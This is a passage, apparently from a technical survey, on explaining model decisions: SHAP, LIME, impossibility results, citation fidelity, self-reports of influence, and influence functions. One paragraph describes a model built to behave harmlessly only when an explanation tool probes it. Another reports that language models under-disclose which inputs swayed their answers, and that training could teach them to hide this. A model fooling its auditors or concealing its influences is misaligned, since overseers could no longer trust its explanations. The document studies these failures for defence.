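*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) replaced the choice of σ with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the three documents arrive one at a time, and the one that turns a refusal into an approval gets the credit. The payslip gets it only if the order is bank statement, payslip, letter, and the letter only if the order is bank statement, letter, payslip. The bank statement gets it in the other four orders. Averaged over all six orders, the bank statement gets 2/3 of the credit, and the payslip and the letter get 1/6 each.

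The general formula for document i in a file of n documents is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S of the other documents, where |S| is the number of documents in S and v(S) is the model's expected output given only those documents. For the payslip, only the group consisting of the bank statement alone contributes to the sum, with weight 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6.

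Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values have three properties together: the values and a starting value add up to the model's output, a missing part gets a value of zero, and a part's value never falls when the model changes so that the part adds at least as much as before to every combination of other parts. They also show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if one changes the weights on the versions of the input. With three documents, the new weights are equal for the six files that contain one or two documents, and they force an exact fit on the empty file and the full one.

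For a linear model whose features are independent, the formula reduces to

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

This is the built-in weight times the feature's distance from its average. Suppose that 90% of past applicants sent a payslip, 50% a letter and 80% a bank statement, independently of one another. An applicant who sends all three gets these values for her points total:

| | Points | Share of past files | SHAP value |
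|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Letter | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Bank statement | 2 | 80% | 0.4 |

The SHAP values add up to 1.0, the difference between her 4 points and the average of 3. (Lundberg and Lee give the model's constant term as the starting value, but the sum is correct only if it starts from the average prediction.) Anyone with the points table and the averages can check these values, so here the post-hoc explanation is nearly as good as the built-in one. But SHAP ranks the letter first, while the built-in explanation ranks the bank statement first, because SHAP values depend partly on other applicants' files and the letter is what sets her apart from them.

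### When the documents overlap

Outside linear models with independent features, SHAP needs a definition of "knowing only the payslip". *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) states that the original definition averages over past cases with the same payslip. Such averages are hard to estimate, so most software fills in the missing documents from randomly chosen past cases.

The choice matters when two documents show the same income. Two of the lender's models could fit past files equally well even though one gives the payslip income a weight of 2 points per €1,000 and the letter income 0, while the other gives them 5 and −3. The applicant's income is €2,000 a month and the average is €1,500, so both models score her 1 point above average.

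| Model (payslip weight, letter weight) | Random filling: payslip, letter | Matching cases: payslip, letter |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 1.0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 5, −3 | 2.5, −1.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Random filling describes each model's arithmetic correctly, but it runs the model on files in which the payslip and the letter disagree, and no past files were like that. Matching cases avoids such files, but it gives half the credit to a letter that the first model ignores. An applicant who wants to know what the software did needs random filling. She can use matching cases to learn something about how informative her documents are instead.

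### Equal values, opposite consequences

Suppose a second lender approves anyone who has either a bank statement or both a payslip and a letter ("B or (P and L)"). Its SHAP values for a full file are again 2/3 for the bank statement and 1/6 each for the payslip and the letter.

| | (P or L) and B | B or (P and L) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values of P, L and B | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| Decision without the bank statement | refuse | approve |
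| Decision with the bank statement alone | refuse | approve |

An applicant who knew only the SHAP values couldn't tell whether she would have been approved without her bank statement. LIME has the same problem if it weights all versions equally, but not if σ is small, because the bank statement's weight is then close to 1 under the first rule and close to 0 under the second.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for features that vary continuously, such as income. It covers every method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the values it gives the features add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function.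 SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input to the real one.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score, and has only the values such a method produces. Any rule she uses to answer satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is how often the rule detects an effect that exists, and specificity is how often it correctly finds none, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. Tossing a coin already gives equality. The proof uses two models that behave differently near the applicant's income, but income gets the same value in both because they also differ at incomes far from hers. This requires a model flexible enough to vary in this way, which includes most neural networks but excludes linear models.

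A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They used each method's explanations to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output reacted to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and plain gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

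SHAP values compare a case with an average, while the user in the theorem asks about a small change near the case, so these results don't make SHAP values wrong. But people do use them to answer that kind of question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. They recommend defining the question and then querying the model repeatedly. For one such question about ten features, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of real effects with no false alarms. That is practical for a small scoring model but takes a lot of computation for a large language model reading long files.

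Grouping related features can also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that values for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that values for whole groups can succeed. If the lender counts the payslip and the letter together as "proof of income", the first rule becomes "income and savings", and income and savings each get 1/2. The lender still has to tell the applicant that both were necessary.

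### Methods that disagree and models that cheat

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled a refused loan for which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

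Some disagreement is harmless. The rows of the LIME table differ from one another and from the SHAP values, but each correctly answers a slightly different question. The danger is that a company with several methods can pick the one that gives the most respectable reason. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree. This would remove the choice, but agreement doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. For example, SHAP and the wide version of LIME agree about the two lenders, but neither distinguishes between them.

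A company can also build a model for which LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations. Both methods test a model on altered versions of a case, and *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) exploits the fact that these versions often look unlike real cases. Its classifier discriminates when an input looks real and decides on harmless grounds when it doesn't, so LIME and SHAP mostly pick up the harmless behaviour. The invented hiring system could favour golfers among real applicants in this way and judge only language certificates whenever a file looked artificial. *SHLIME* (2025) examines defences against such attacks, and an auditor can make them harder by testing with documents from real files. Nobody can manipulate a published points table this way, because altering the sum changes the decisions.

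### Should the model be simpler instead?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining a model's decisions afterwards is the wrong goal. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace the model. An explanation that doesn't match perfectly is wrong for some people, who can't know that theirs is wrong.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can approximate one that doesn't. The approximation may predict the scores well and still be wrong about which evidence produced them. She proposes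 calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain an error. On data from one Florida county, a three-rule model was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

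A defendant can check in seconds which rule applied to him and whether the record behind it is right.

Rudin considers a legal ban on black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well, or at least a duty to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) revises the proposal to make the company prove that no interpretable model performs as well, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be allowed.

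Supporters of post-hoc methods answer that these methods work on any model. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted this flexibility so that developers could compare very different models in the same terms. In one example, a classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but their method, LIME, showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. That word occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The explanation didn't need to be exact to show that the classifier would not work well on other data. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also call these methods versatile but warn that their explanations may not reflect how the model actually reached its decision.

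Both sides have a point, for different uses. A developer looking for bugs can test a rough explanation with experiments and loses little if it is wrong. A refused applicant gets one explanation and has to base her appeal on it. Rudin's argument is convincing for decisions based on a table of meaningful facts, such as age, income or past convictions. It is weaker for essays and other long texts, where models with visible weights have so far been somewhat less accurate and where even a points system needs an opaque model to process the text.

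### Tracing a score for teaching

In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested post-hoc explanations on 6,005 transcript segments, each covering 15 minutes of an American elementary mathematics lesson. An expert had rated each segment from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback to students.

Bueno and colleagues trained eight small language models, such as BERT, to predict the experts' ratings, and used SHAP to rank the sentences that drove each prediction. They also prompted nine larger open models to rate a segment and then list the ten sentences that had most influenced the score. For each model, they removed the top ten sentences from each of the 1,230 test segments, one after another, and had the model rate the segments again. For six of the models, they also removed random sentences of similar length.

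The table shows how far the predicted rating fell per removed sentence, on average:

| Model | Sentences chosen by | Chosen sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| DeBERTaV3 large | SHAP | 0.005 | −0.006 |
| Qwen3 235B | the model itself | 0.039 | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | the model itself | 0.017 | −0.008 |
| Mistral Small | the model itself | 0.003 | 0.002 |

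Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the language models' own choices of evidence. The two approaches mostly choose different sentences. Their overlap, the number of shared sentences divided by the number that either one chose, averaged 0.085, so two lists of ten had one or two sentences in common.

Qwen3 235B, however, had the largest shift in the table when its own list was used. In SHAP's favour, Qwen moved ahead of BERT large only at the tenth removal, when its total shift jumped from 0.25 to 0.39. A good ranking should have its largest effects at the start, as BERT's did. For six of the nine prompted models, the tenth removal caused the largest step, which the paper doesn't explain. BERT's ratings also varied much less from segment to segment than Qwen's, so a shift of 0.33 after ten removals was a bigger change for BERT.

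Other features of the test make the comparison harder to interpret. The averages keep the sign of each change, so when removing sentences raises some teachers' ratings and lowers others', even strong effects can cancel out. The instructions given to the language models for choosing sentences also described the score as an expert's, when it was a model's prediction. A model that followed them would choose sentences that would impress an expert rather than those that had changed its own rating.

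Bueno and colleagues also tested both kinds of list on the same model, BERT. Removing the sentences SHAP selected had much more effect than removing those the language models selected. This was expected, since SHAP had analysed BERT itself and the language models had no access to it. In the reverse test, which is better evidence, the single sentence that SHAP ranked highest for a small model often shifted a large model's rating too.

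A more basic problem is that the models' ratings were too inaccurate to be much worth explaining. The best trained model, DeBERTaV3 large, was off by 0.96 points on average, the same as a constant guess that gives every segment one middling rating. Its squared error was slightly lower than the constant guess's, at 1.31 against 1.35. Its predictions had a standard deviation of only 0.16, compared with 1.14 for the experts' ratings, and removing its ten top sentences lowered the rating by a total of 0.05. The prompted models used more of the scale but made larger errors than the constant guess.

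Suppose DeBERTa gives a teacher a score of 4.2, and SHAP correctly identifies the question that raised it from 4.1. The trace is faithful, but the model would have given her about 4.1 whatever she had said. Only one expert rated each segment, so nobody can tell how much of the error comes from the experts and how much from the models not using the text. Either way, a teacher should ask whether the model does better than a constant guess before asking which sentences it used.

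### Can an open model explain a closed one?

SHAP and LIME need many runs of the model, and methods that examine a network's internal values need the network itself. Companies often allow neither. A researcher might then study an open model that gives the same answers and assume that both models reach those answers in the same way.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage. For each model, they recorded the log-odds of its answer and how much the log-odds changed when they removed each sentence. They measured how well one model's numbers predicted another's, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the typical pair of models, agreement was 0.72 on the answers but only 0.45 on the effects of removing sentences. When they removed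 single words instead, agreement on the effects fell to 0.17.

Much of the models' agreement on answers arises because they all tend to say yes when the right answer is yes. Among questions with the same right answer, the gap between agreement on answers and agreement on reasons nearly disappears, with 0.50 against 0.43 where that answer is yes and 0.41 against 0.43 where it is no. It is therefore safer to conclude that agreement on answers is poor evidence of agreement on sources than that models agree on answers but disagree on reasons.

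Attention was even less useful. The open models' attention patterns over the text were very similar, with a typical agreement of about 0.9, but they barely predicted the effects of removal.

Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage had most influenced GPT-4o's answer. On the one-third of questions where a single sentence gave the strongest support, Qwen was right 82% of the time, compared with 29% for picking at random and 63% for picking the sentence by its overlap in wording. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time, and its confidence didn't help show which guesses to trust. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

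Chlenski and colleagues checked Qwen's guesses by running the removal test on GPT-4o itself, through OpenAI's paid service for developers. An auditor who can send altered files to a closed system can do the same without a substitute model. A rejected applicant usually can't, and if the evidence in her file is spread over several documents, an open model is about as likely to identify the wrong one as the right one.

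## Do the sources a language model cites match the ones that changed its answer?

A rejected applicant usually can't rerun a lender's language model, but the model may include citations with its reasons. ProvenAI, a research system by Faizan and Alharthi, produces citations in a typical way. It searches 509,300 passages for the ten closest to a question, labels them R0, R1 and so on, and puts the start of each into a prompt. The prompt also contains instructions for a language model to answer the question and cite passages by label. Software then extracts the labels from the answer and shows them as sources.

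The software can identify the ten passages it put into the prompt but not which of them the model used, because the model writes a citation label the way it writes any other word, by picking a likely continuation of the text. A passage that states the answer is likely to be cited even if the model learned the answer in training, so a correct citation can name a source the model didn't use. Van Dort and Heuss, cited by Abbas and colleagues, found that in a model with 8 billion parameters, the process that writes citations runs in parallel to the one that produces the answer and follows shallow rules of thumb. That would help explain how Khan and Bhuyan could redirect a citation by copying four words into another passage.

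### Finding the influential sentences

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) look for the sentences that influenced an answer instead of asking the model to name them. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no source supports the false statement, but the misread sentence influenced it. A reader who wants to correct the mistake needs to see that sentence.

The method works like LIME but counts all versions of the source text equally. It makes each version by keeping or dropping each sentence at random, then fits a weighted sum to the log-odds of the model's original answer instead of its probability. A penalty sets most of the weights to zero, and the remaining weights are the sentences' scores. If a user selects one statement in the answer, the method uses the probability of that statement alone.

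The penalty keeps the number of runs low. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that a model often relies on only a few of its sources, so the method can need fewer runs than there are sources. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. They needed 32 random versions of the text to find the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer. Removing both sentences had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each one separately, so a weighted sum described the model well.

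A weighted sum works less well when documents duplicate one another. In the three-document application, LIME's weighted sum gave each income document some credit but underestimated the effect of removing both.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged such scores by how well they predicted the effects of further removals. They removed the highest-scoring sentences, as in the comprehensiveness test, and removed random groups to check whether the scores ranked the effects correctly. They found the method effective on news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles, using two small models. They also compared influence with support. A statement is less likely to be accurate if the sentences that influenced it don't support it. Showing a model the sentences that influenced its statements greatly improved its ability to check them.

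Several later methods are based on removing sources. According to Abbas and colleagues, AttriBoT reduces the computation needed to remove sources one at a time, and ARC-JSD measures how much removing a sentence shifts the whole range of possible answers. SelfCite rewards a model in training for citing sentences that pass tests of necessity and sufficiency, which could bring its citations closer to the influential sources. All of these methods share the weakness that Abbas and colleagues measured, because removing a passage does little to show whether an answer came from the passage or from the model's memory.

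### Can a model report what changed its answer?

It would be cheaper if the model could say truthfully what its answer depended on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested this with questions that came with a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer might be X. They asked the model to end its answer with a line naming any information it had relied on, or "none". They then removed the hint and asked the same question four more times. If c is the number of times the model gave the hinted answer anyway, the hint was

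- influential, if the model gave the hinted answer with the hint present and c was 0 or 1
- not influential, if the model gave a different answer with the hint present, or c was 3 or 4
- unscored otherwise

For example, if a user suggests that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the model agrees, but it answers Canberra in four runs without that suggestion, it should credit the user. If the user had suggested Canberra, the model would have given that answer anyway and should write "none", so the user would know that it agreed independently.

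The overall score is balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of influential hints credited + share of non-influential hints not credited)

A model that always writes "none" gets 0.50, and so does one that always credits the user or guesses at random.

Zhou and colleagues gave eleven frontier models 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, with right and wrong suggestions from users. The table shows six of the models.

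| Model | Influential suggestions credited | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models credited only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 credited more, but they also often credited suggestions that hadn't changed their answers. Wrong suggestions influenced at most about 6% of the models' answers to trivia questions and 12% of their answers to questions about misconceptions.

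Disclosure also depended on where the hint appeared. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited 92% of influential hints when they came as an answer key in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), but only 8% when they came from the user. GPT-5 credited none of its influential answer keys, though there were only eight.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users often don't see it. Zhou and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B to state in its reasoning when a suggestion was shaping its answer. Its balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer, where it didn't credit any of the influential suggestions. Training examples that ended with "none" probably didn't cause this gap, since leaving that line out gave almost the same result, 0.73 and 0.50. Without this training, telling the model to name only information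 that had changed its answer raised its score only from 0.49 to 0.51.

The paper's own method, CREDIT, trains the model to write a correct final line. It runs the removal test on each of the model's own responses, replaces the last line with one that matches the result, and trains the model on the corrected responses. This requires no hand labeling. On a test set of 105 trivia questions, it raised the balanced accuracy of four open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. After training, Qwen3-8B failed to credit 14% of influential suggestions and wrongly credited 14% of the others. Training with shuffled labels left its balanced accuracy at 0.50, so the gain came from the labels, not from practice writing the line.

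These scores are less impressive when compared with a simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it. That rule scores 0.76 to 0.89 without any training, because models rarely give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. But the rule is useless among answers that match the suggestion, because it credits all of them. On those answers, the three main trained models scored 0.74 to 0.82 on the test set and 0.69 to 0.75 on the 1,708 questions, compared with 0.50 to 0.66 for the frontier models. CREDIT therefore teaches a model to distinguish dependence from agreement, but the model still makes many mistakes.

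The kinds of information covered in training also affect what the model learns. After Qwen3-8B was trained on user suggestions alone, its score for crediting the output of software tools fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to credit either the user or nothing. CREDIT's full training also covers retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The full training helped with some kinds of hint that it had not included, but hardly at all with notes in the system prompt.

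A real file contains several documents, so the tests with two conflicting hints are closest to an actual decision. In these tests, the three main models scored only 0.75 to 0.79. When the influential hint was another AI's answer, the two Qwen models credited it in 8% to 9% of cases.

The four trained models were small (7 to 14 billion parameters), and the questions had short answers. When Qwen drafted the final line in its reasoning, the actual final line contradicted the draft 26% of the time. Zhou and colleagues advise organisations making high-stakes decisions to keep rerunning the model without each piece of information, and to use the model's own statement only as a supplement. They also warn that the same labels could train a model to hide what influenced it.

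Influence is also defined by removing only one piece of information at a time. In the three-document application, removing either proof of income leaves the other in place, so an accurate line would name the bank statement and neither proof of income.

### A gap that rests on one question

Faizan and Alharthi built ProvenAI to compare citations with influence, but their large experiment measured only citations. It used 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that marks the documents needed for each answer. Citation fidelity is an F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P and R are the precision and recall of the citations against those documents. The average was 71.55%, while the model answered 53.53% of the questions correctly. Each question typically needs two documents, and a model that cites only one of them scores 67%, so the average could include many answers with one of the two citations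 missing. The score would also be the same if the model had answered every question from memory and given the same citations.

Faizan and Alharthi switched off the removal tests in this run because they would have required eleven runs of the model per question instead of one. Their evidence for what they call the citation-influence gap comes from a single question, about the nationality of Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood. The model cited the two right documents. Faizan and Alharthi classed one of them as used, the other as a "hallucinated citation", and seven of the eight uncited documents as influential.

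These labels depend on the median cut-off, which here counts at least half of the documents as influential. The ten scores average 0.97, so their shortfalls from 1 add up to only about 0.3, and even the lowest score must have been roughly 0.65 or more. By the same measure, removing the "hallucinated" source changed more than half of the answer's words, and the source missed the cut-off only because removing the other documents changed even more.

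The sources a model cites may well differ often from the ones that changed its answer, as Zhou and colleagues' results suggest happens with user suggestions. To measure how often, one could run the removal tests on a random sample of a few hundred of the 7,405 questions and count changes in the answer's meaning rather than its wording.

### Real quotations and real numbers

Software can easily check whether a quotation appears in its source. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tried this on 216 invented answers to job-interview questions. A language model judged each answer on three criteria and quoted the answer to support its judgments. If the software couldn't find a quotation in the candidate's answer, that judgment no longer counted, and the system could defer the decision instead of recommending for or against the candidate.

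The model rarely invented quotations, so only 6 of the 648 judgments failed the check. Applying the check reduced the number of recommendations from 200 to 195, and the number that disagreed with the reference decisions from nine to eight. In an earlier round with another 216 answers, it left the number of disagreements unchanged at 26. The reference decisions came mostly from AI, and the same family of models had written the candidates' answers, so none of these figures measures how many recommendations were correct.

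Alsayed points out that a real quotation can still be irrelevant. The model can also add a quotation after making its decision for other reasons. The hypothetical hiring system that favours golfers could quote the applicant's language certificate word for word and pass this check every time.

Numbers are harder to trace than quotations because the same number can occur in many places. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied research papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. They traced numbers from 18 papers back to the agents' files and found 53 results without proper support. Six were not recorded as results anywhere in the files. The other 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, but in the files that number appeared only as the time in seconds that a step had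 taken.

A program that checks only whether a number appears somewhere in the files will therefore miss most of these errors. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' two samples, such a check accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. A lender's software could likewise wrongly accept a decision letter that gave the applicant's income as €2,000 when the only matching figure was a rent payment on her bank statement.

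Their own checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the files, such as column headings and file names. It then tries ten slightly different values in place of the real one, which for 0.4583 range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the number only if the words and labels match well enough and the real value scores higher than all ten.

Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, people judged 78 to be traceable to the right result. But most of the numbers it didn't certify were traceable too, 72% in one sample and an estimated 57% in the other, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, accepted 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source. The two methods work best together. Among numbers not used to tune the checker, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were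 traceable.

### Memory or document?

Sometimes a model's answer comes from its memory rather than from the passages in the file. Abbas and colleagues looked for such answers by changing a fact in the passages. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that this test shows how a model handles a conflict between the passage and its memory, but not where its answer came from when the two agreed.

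They took 113 questions that the small model Llama-3.1-8B could answer from memory, and asked each one again with different kinds of passage:

| Passage | Gave the remembered answer | Gave the conflicting answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with memory | 99.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Contradicts memory | 31.0% | 63.7% | 5.3% |
| Contradicts memory, with its words shuffled | 60.2% | 31.9% | 8.0% |
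| Unrelated to the question | 88.5% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Contains evidence for both answers | 64.6% | 7.1% | 28.3% |

In the first row, the answer could have come from the passage or the model's memory. In the second row, the model often ignored a passage that contradicted its memory, though on another set of questions it followed the passage about 94% of the time.

Yu and colleagues also tested how well ContextCite's scores distinguished answers that followed the conflicting passage from answers that followed the model's memory. The scores correctly ranked pairs containing one answer of each kind 87% of the time. That is much better than the 54% to 67% that Abbas and colleagues found for removing a passage, but the task was easier. Removing the passage makes an answer unlikely if it contradicts the model's memory, but may not if the two agree.

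Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, try to detect the source of an answer from a model's internal activity, without creating a conflict between sources. They wrote prompts based on Wikipedia that left the model only one source. If the model already knew a name, they deleted it from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it didn't, they left the name in. Simple classifiers trained to tell the two cases apart reached F1 scores of up to 0.96.

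When both the model's memory and the passage could supply the answer, a classifier attributed it to the passage in 87.1% of cases. Nobody knows the true source in those cases, so this figure can't be checked directly. It may partly reflect only that the answer appeared in the text. When Brink and colleagues put the right answer into an otherwise unrelated passage, the same kind of classifier scored 0.72, down from a near-perfect score on ordinary questions. The method also requires access to the model's internal values and a new classifier for each model, so a lender could use it but an applicant couldn't.

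A model's memory is unlikely to contain an applicant's income, but it may contain assumptions about her employer or neighbourhood. If one of these changed the decision, the model would have no document to cite. Rerunning the decision with each document removed in turn could show that it didn't depend on any single document, but not which assumption the model had used.

### How readers use the links

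Even accurate links help only if people act on what they find in the sources. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) studied 26 researchers and engineers at NASA who edited AI-written drafts discussing four papers on Mars exploration. For one task, the participants used a chat assistant that linked its sentences to passages in the papers, as commercial products do. For the other, they used the PaperTrail tool, which splits the assistant's answers and the papers into separate claims and matches them by meaning. It marks claims in the answer that have no match and lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out.

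Participants trusted the language model less with PaperTrail than with ordinary links, rating their trust at 3.68 and 4.22 respectively on a seven-point scale. But they kept about as much of the draft. On a scale where 1 means they changed nothing, the averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, which is not a significant difference. They also found PaperTrail harder to use, and it took about 90 seconds to answer a question.

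Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning the interface under time pressure left people with little energy for editing. They also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished the study, some because they barely used the tools and others because delays kept them from engaging with the information. People at work may also give up on a slow tool, so the effect on trust could be smaller outside the study.

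Counting changed words is also an imperfect measure of reliance. People may leave a claim unchanged because they checked it and found it was right, and they may rewrite a paragraph but keep its mistakes. A better test would be to plant errors in the drafts and count how many of them people corrected with each kind of link.

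## Can a prediction be traced to the training data behind it?

In the invented panda answer, a direct match with "Pandas and koalas are specialists" added 1.8 to the sum because of the scores people had given earlier students. A complete trace of that 1.8 would lead back to those students' answers. Tracing why the invented hiring system favours golfers would likewise lead back to the records of past hires.

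The ideal test removes one example from the training data, retrains the model in the same way and compares the predictions. This applies the removal test to training data instead of the documents in a case. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.2 billion documents in the training data of the open language model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, so testing each one separately would take 3.2 billion training runs.

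Two models trained on the same data also differ by chance, because training usually starts from random numbers and goes through the data in random order. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes both, so that only the data differ between runs. The test then shows what one specific model would have done with different data, not what newly trained models would do on average. Someone disputing a decision needs to know about the specific model that made it.

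### Estimating the result of retraining

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining. It calculates what would happen if the example counted very slightly less, and extends that to full removal:

change in prediction ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, and ∇ℓ(z) describes how the model's error on example z changes as each parameter increases. The Hessian, H, is the curvature of the average error over the training data, which measures how sharply that error rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. ∇f describes how the new prediction changes as each parameter increases.

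A model with one parameter can be checked by hand. Suppose a lender offers each applicant θ times her monthly income, and learns θ from four past loans by minimizing the total squared error. With income x and loan y in thousands of euros, this gives θ = Σxy / Σx² = 20/10 = 2. The lender therefore offers €6,000 to a new applicant who earns €3,000 a month.

If the error on one loan is ½(θx − y)², then ∇ℓ(z) = x(θx − y), H = Σx²/n = 2.5 and ∇f = 3. For loan D in the table, ∇ℓ(z) = 2 × (4 − 2) = 4, so the estimated change in the offer is ¼ × 3 × 4 / 2.5 = 1.2, or €1,200. Retraining on the other three loans gives θ = 16/6, which raises the offer by €2,000.

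| Past loan | Income | Amount | Estimated change in the offer | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1,000 | €2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| B | €1,000 | €4,000 | −€600 | −€667 |
| C | €2,000 | €5,000 | −€600 | −€1,000 |
| D | €2,000 | €2,000 | +€1,200 | +€2,000 |

The estimates have the right signs, but they are too small and make B and C look equally important. This happens because the formula keeps H fixed, even though removing C or D takes away 4 of the 10 units in Σx². The error shrinks as the data grow. If the lender had 100 copies of each loan, removing one copy of D would raise the offer by €12.05, and the formula gives €12.

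Removing all 100 copies of D would still raise the offer by €2,000. But a trace that listed each copy's influence as €12 would make them all look unimportant, so duplicates cause the same problem in training data as in a case file.

### What changes in a neural network

The formula assumes that training has minimized the average error, so that any small change to the weights would raise it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that neural networks usually violate this assumption. Developers rarely train them all the way to a minimum, and changing the weights in some directions leaves the error flat or lowers it. Where the error is flat, H has no inverse. The lender whose payslips and letters always agreed would have this problem too, because its data determined only the sum of the two weights.

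The usual remedy adds a small amount of artificial curvature, but this changes what the formula estimates. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the result approximates a model that fits the example better or worse while a penalty keeps its parameters and outputs close to the original. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets influence scores as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of what would happen if the model were retrained without it.

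H is also enormous, with a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, it would have a billion billion entries. Practical methods approximate H or leave it out. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones.

### How well do the estimates predict retraining?

Newer methods follow the steps of training instead of assuming that it reached a minimum. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, works backwards through every step and calculates exactly how the prediction would respond to a tiny change in each example's weight. Doing this for one prediction takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

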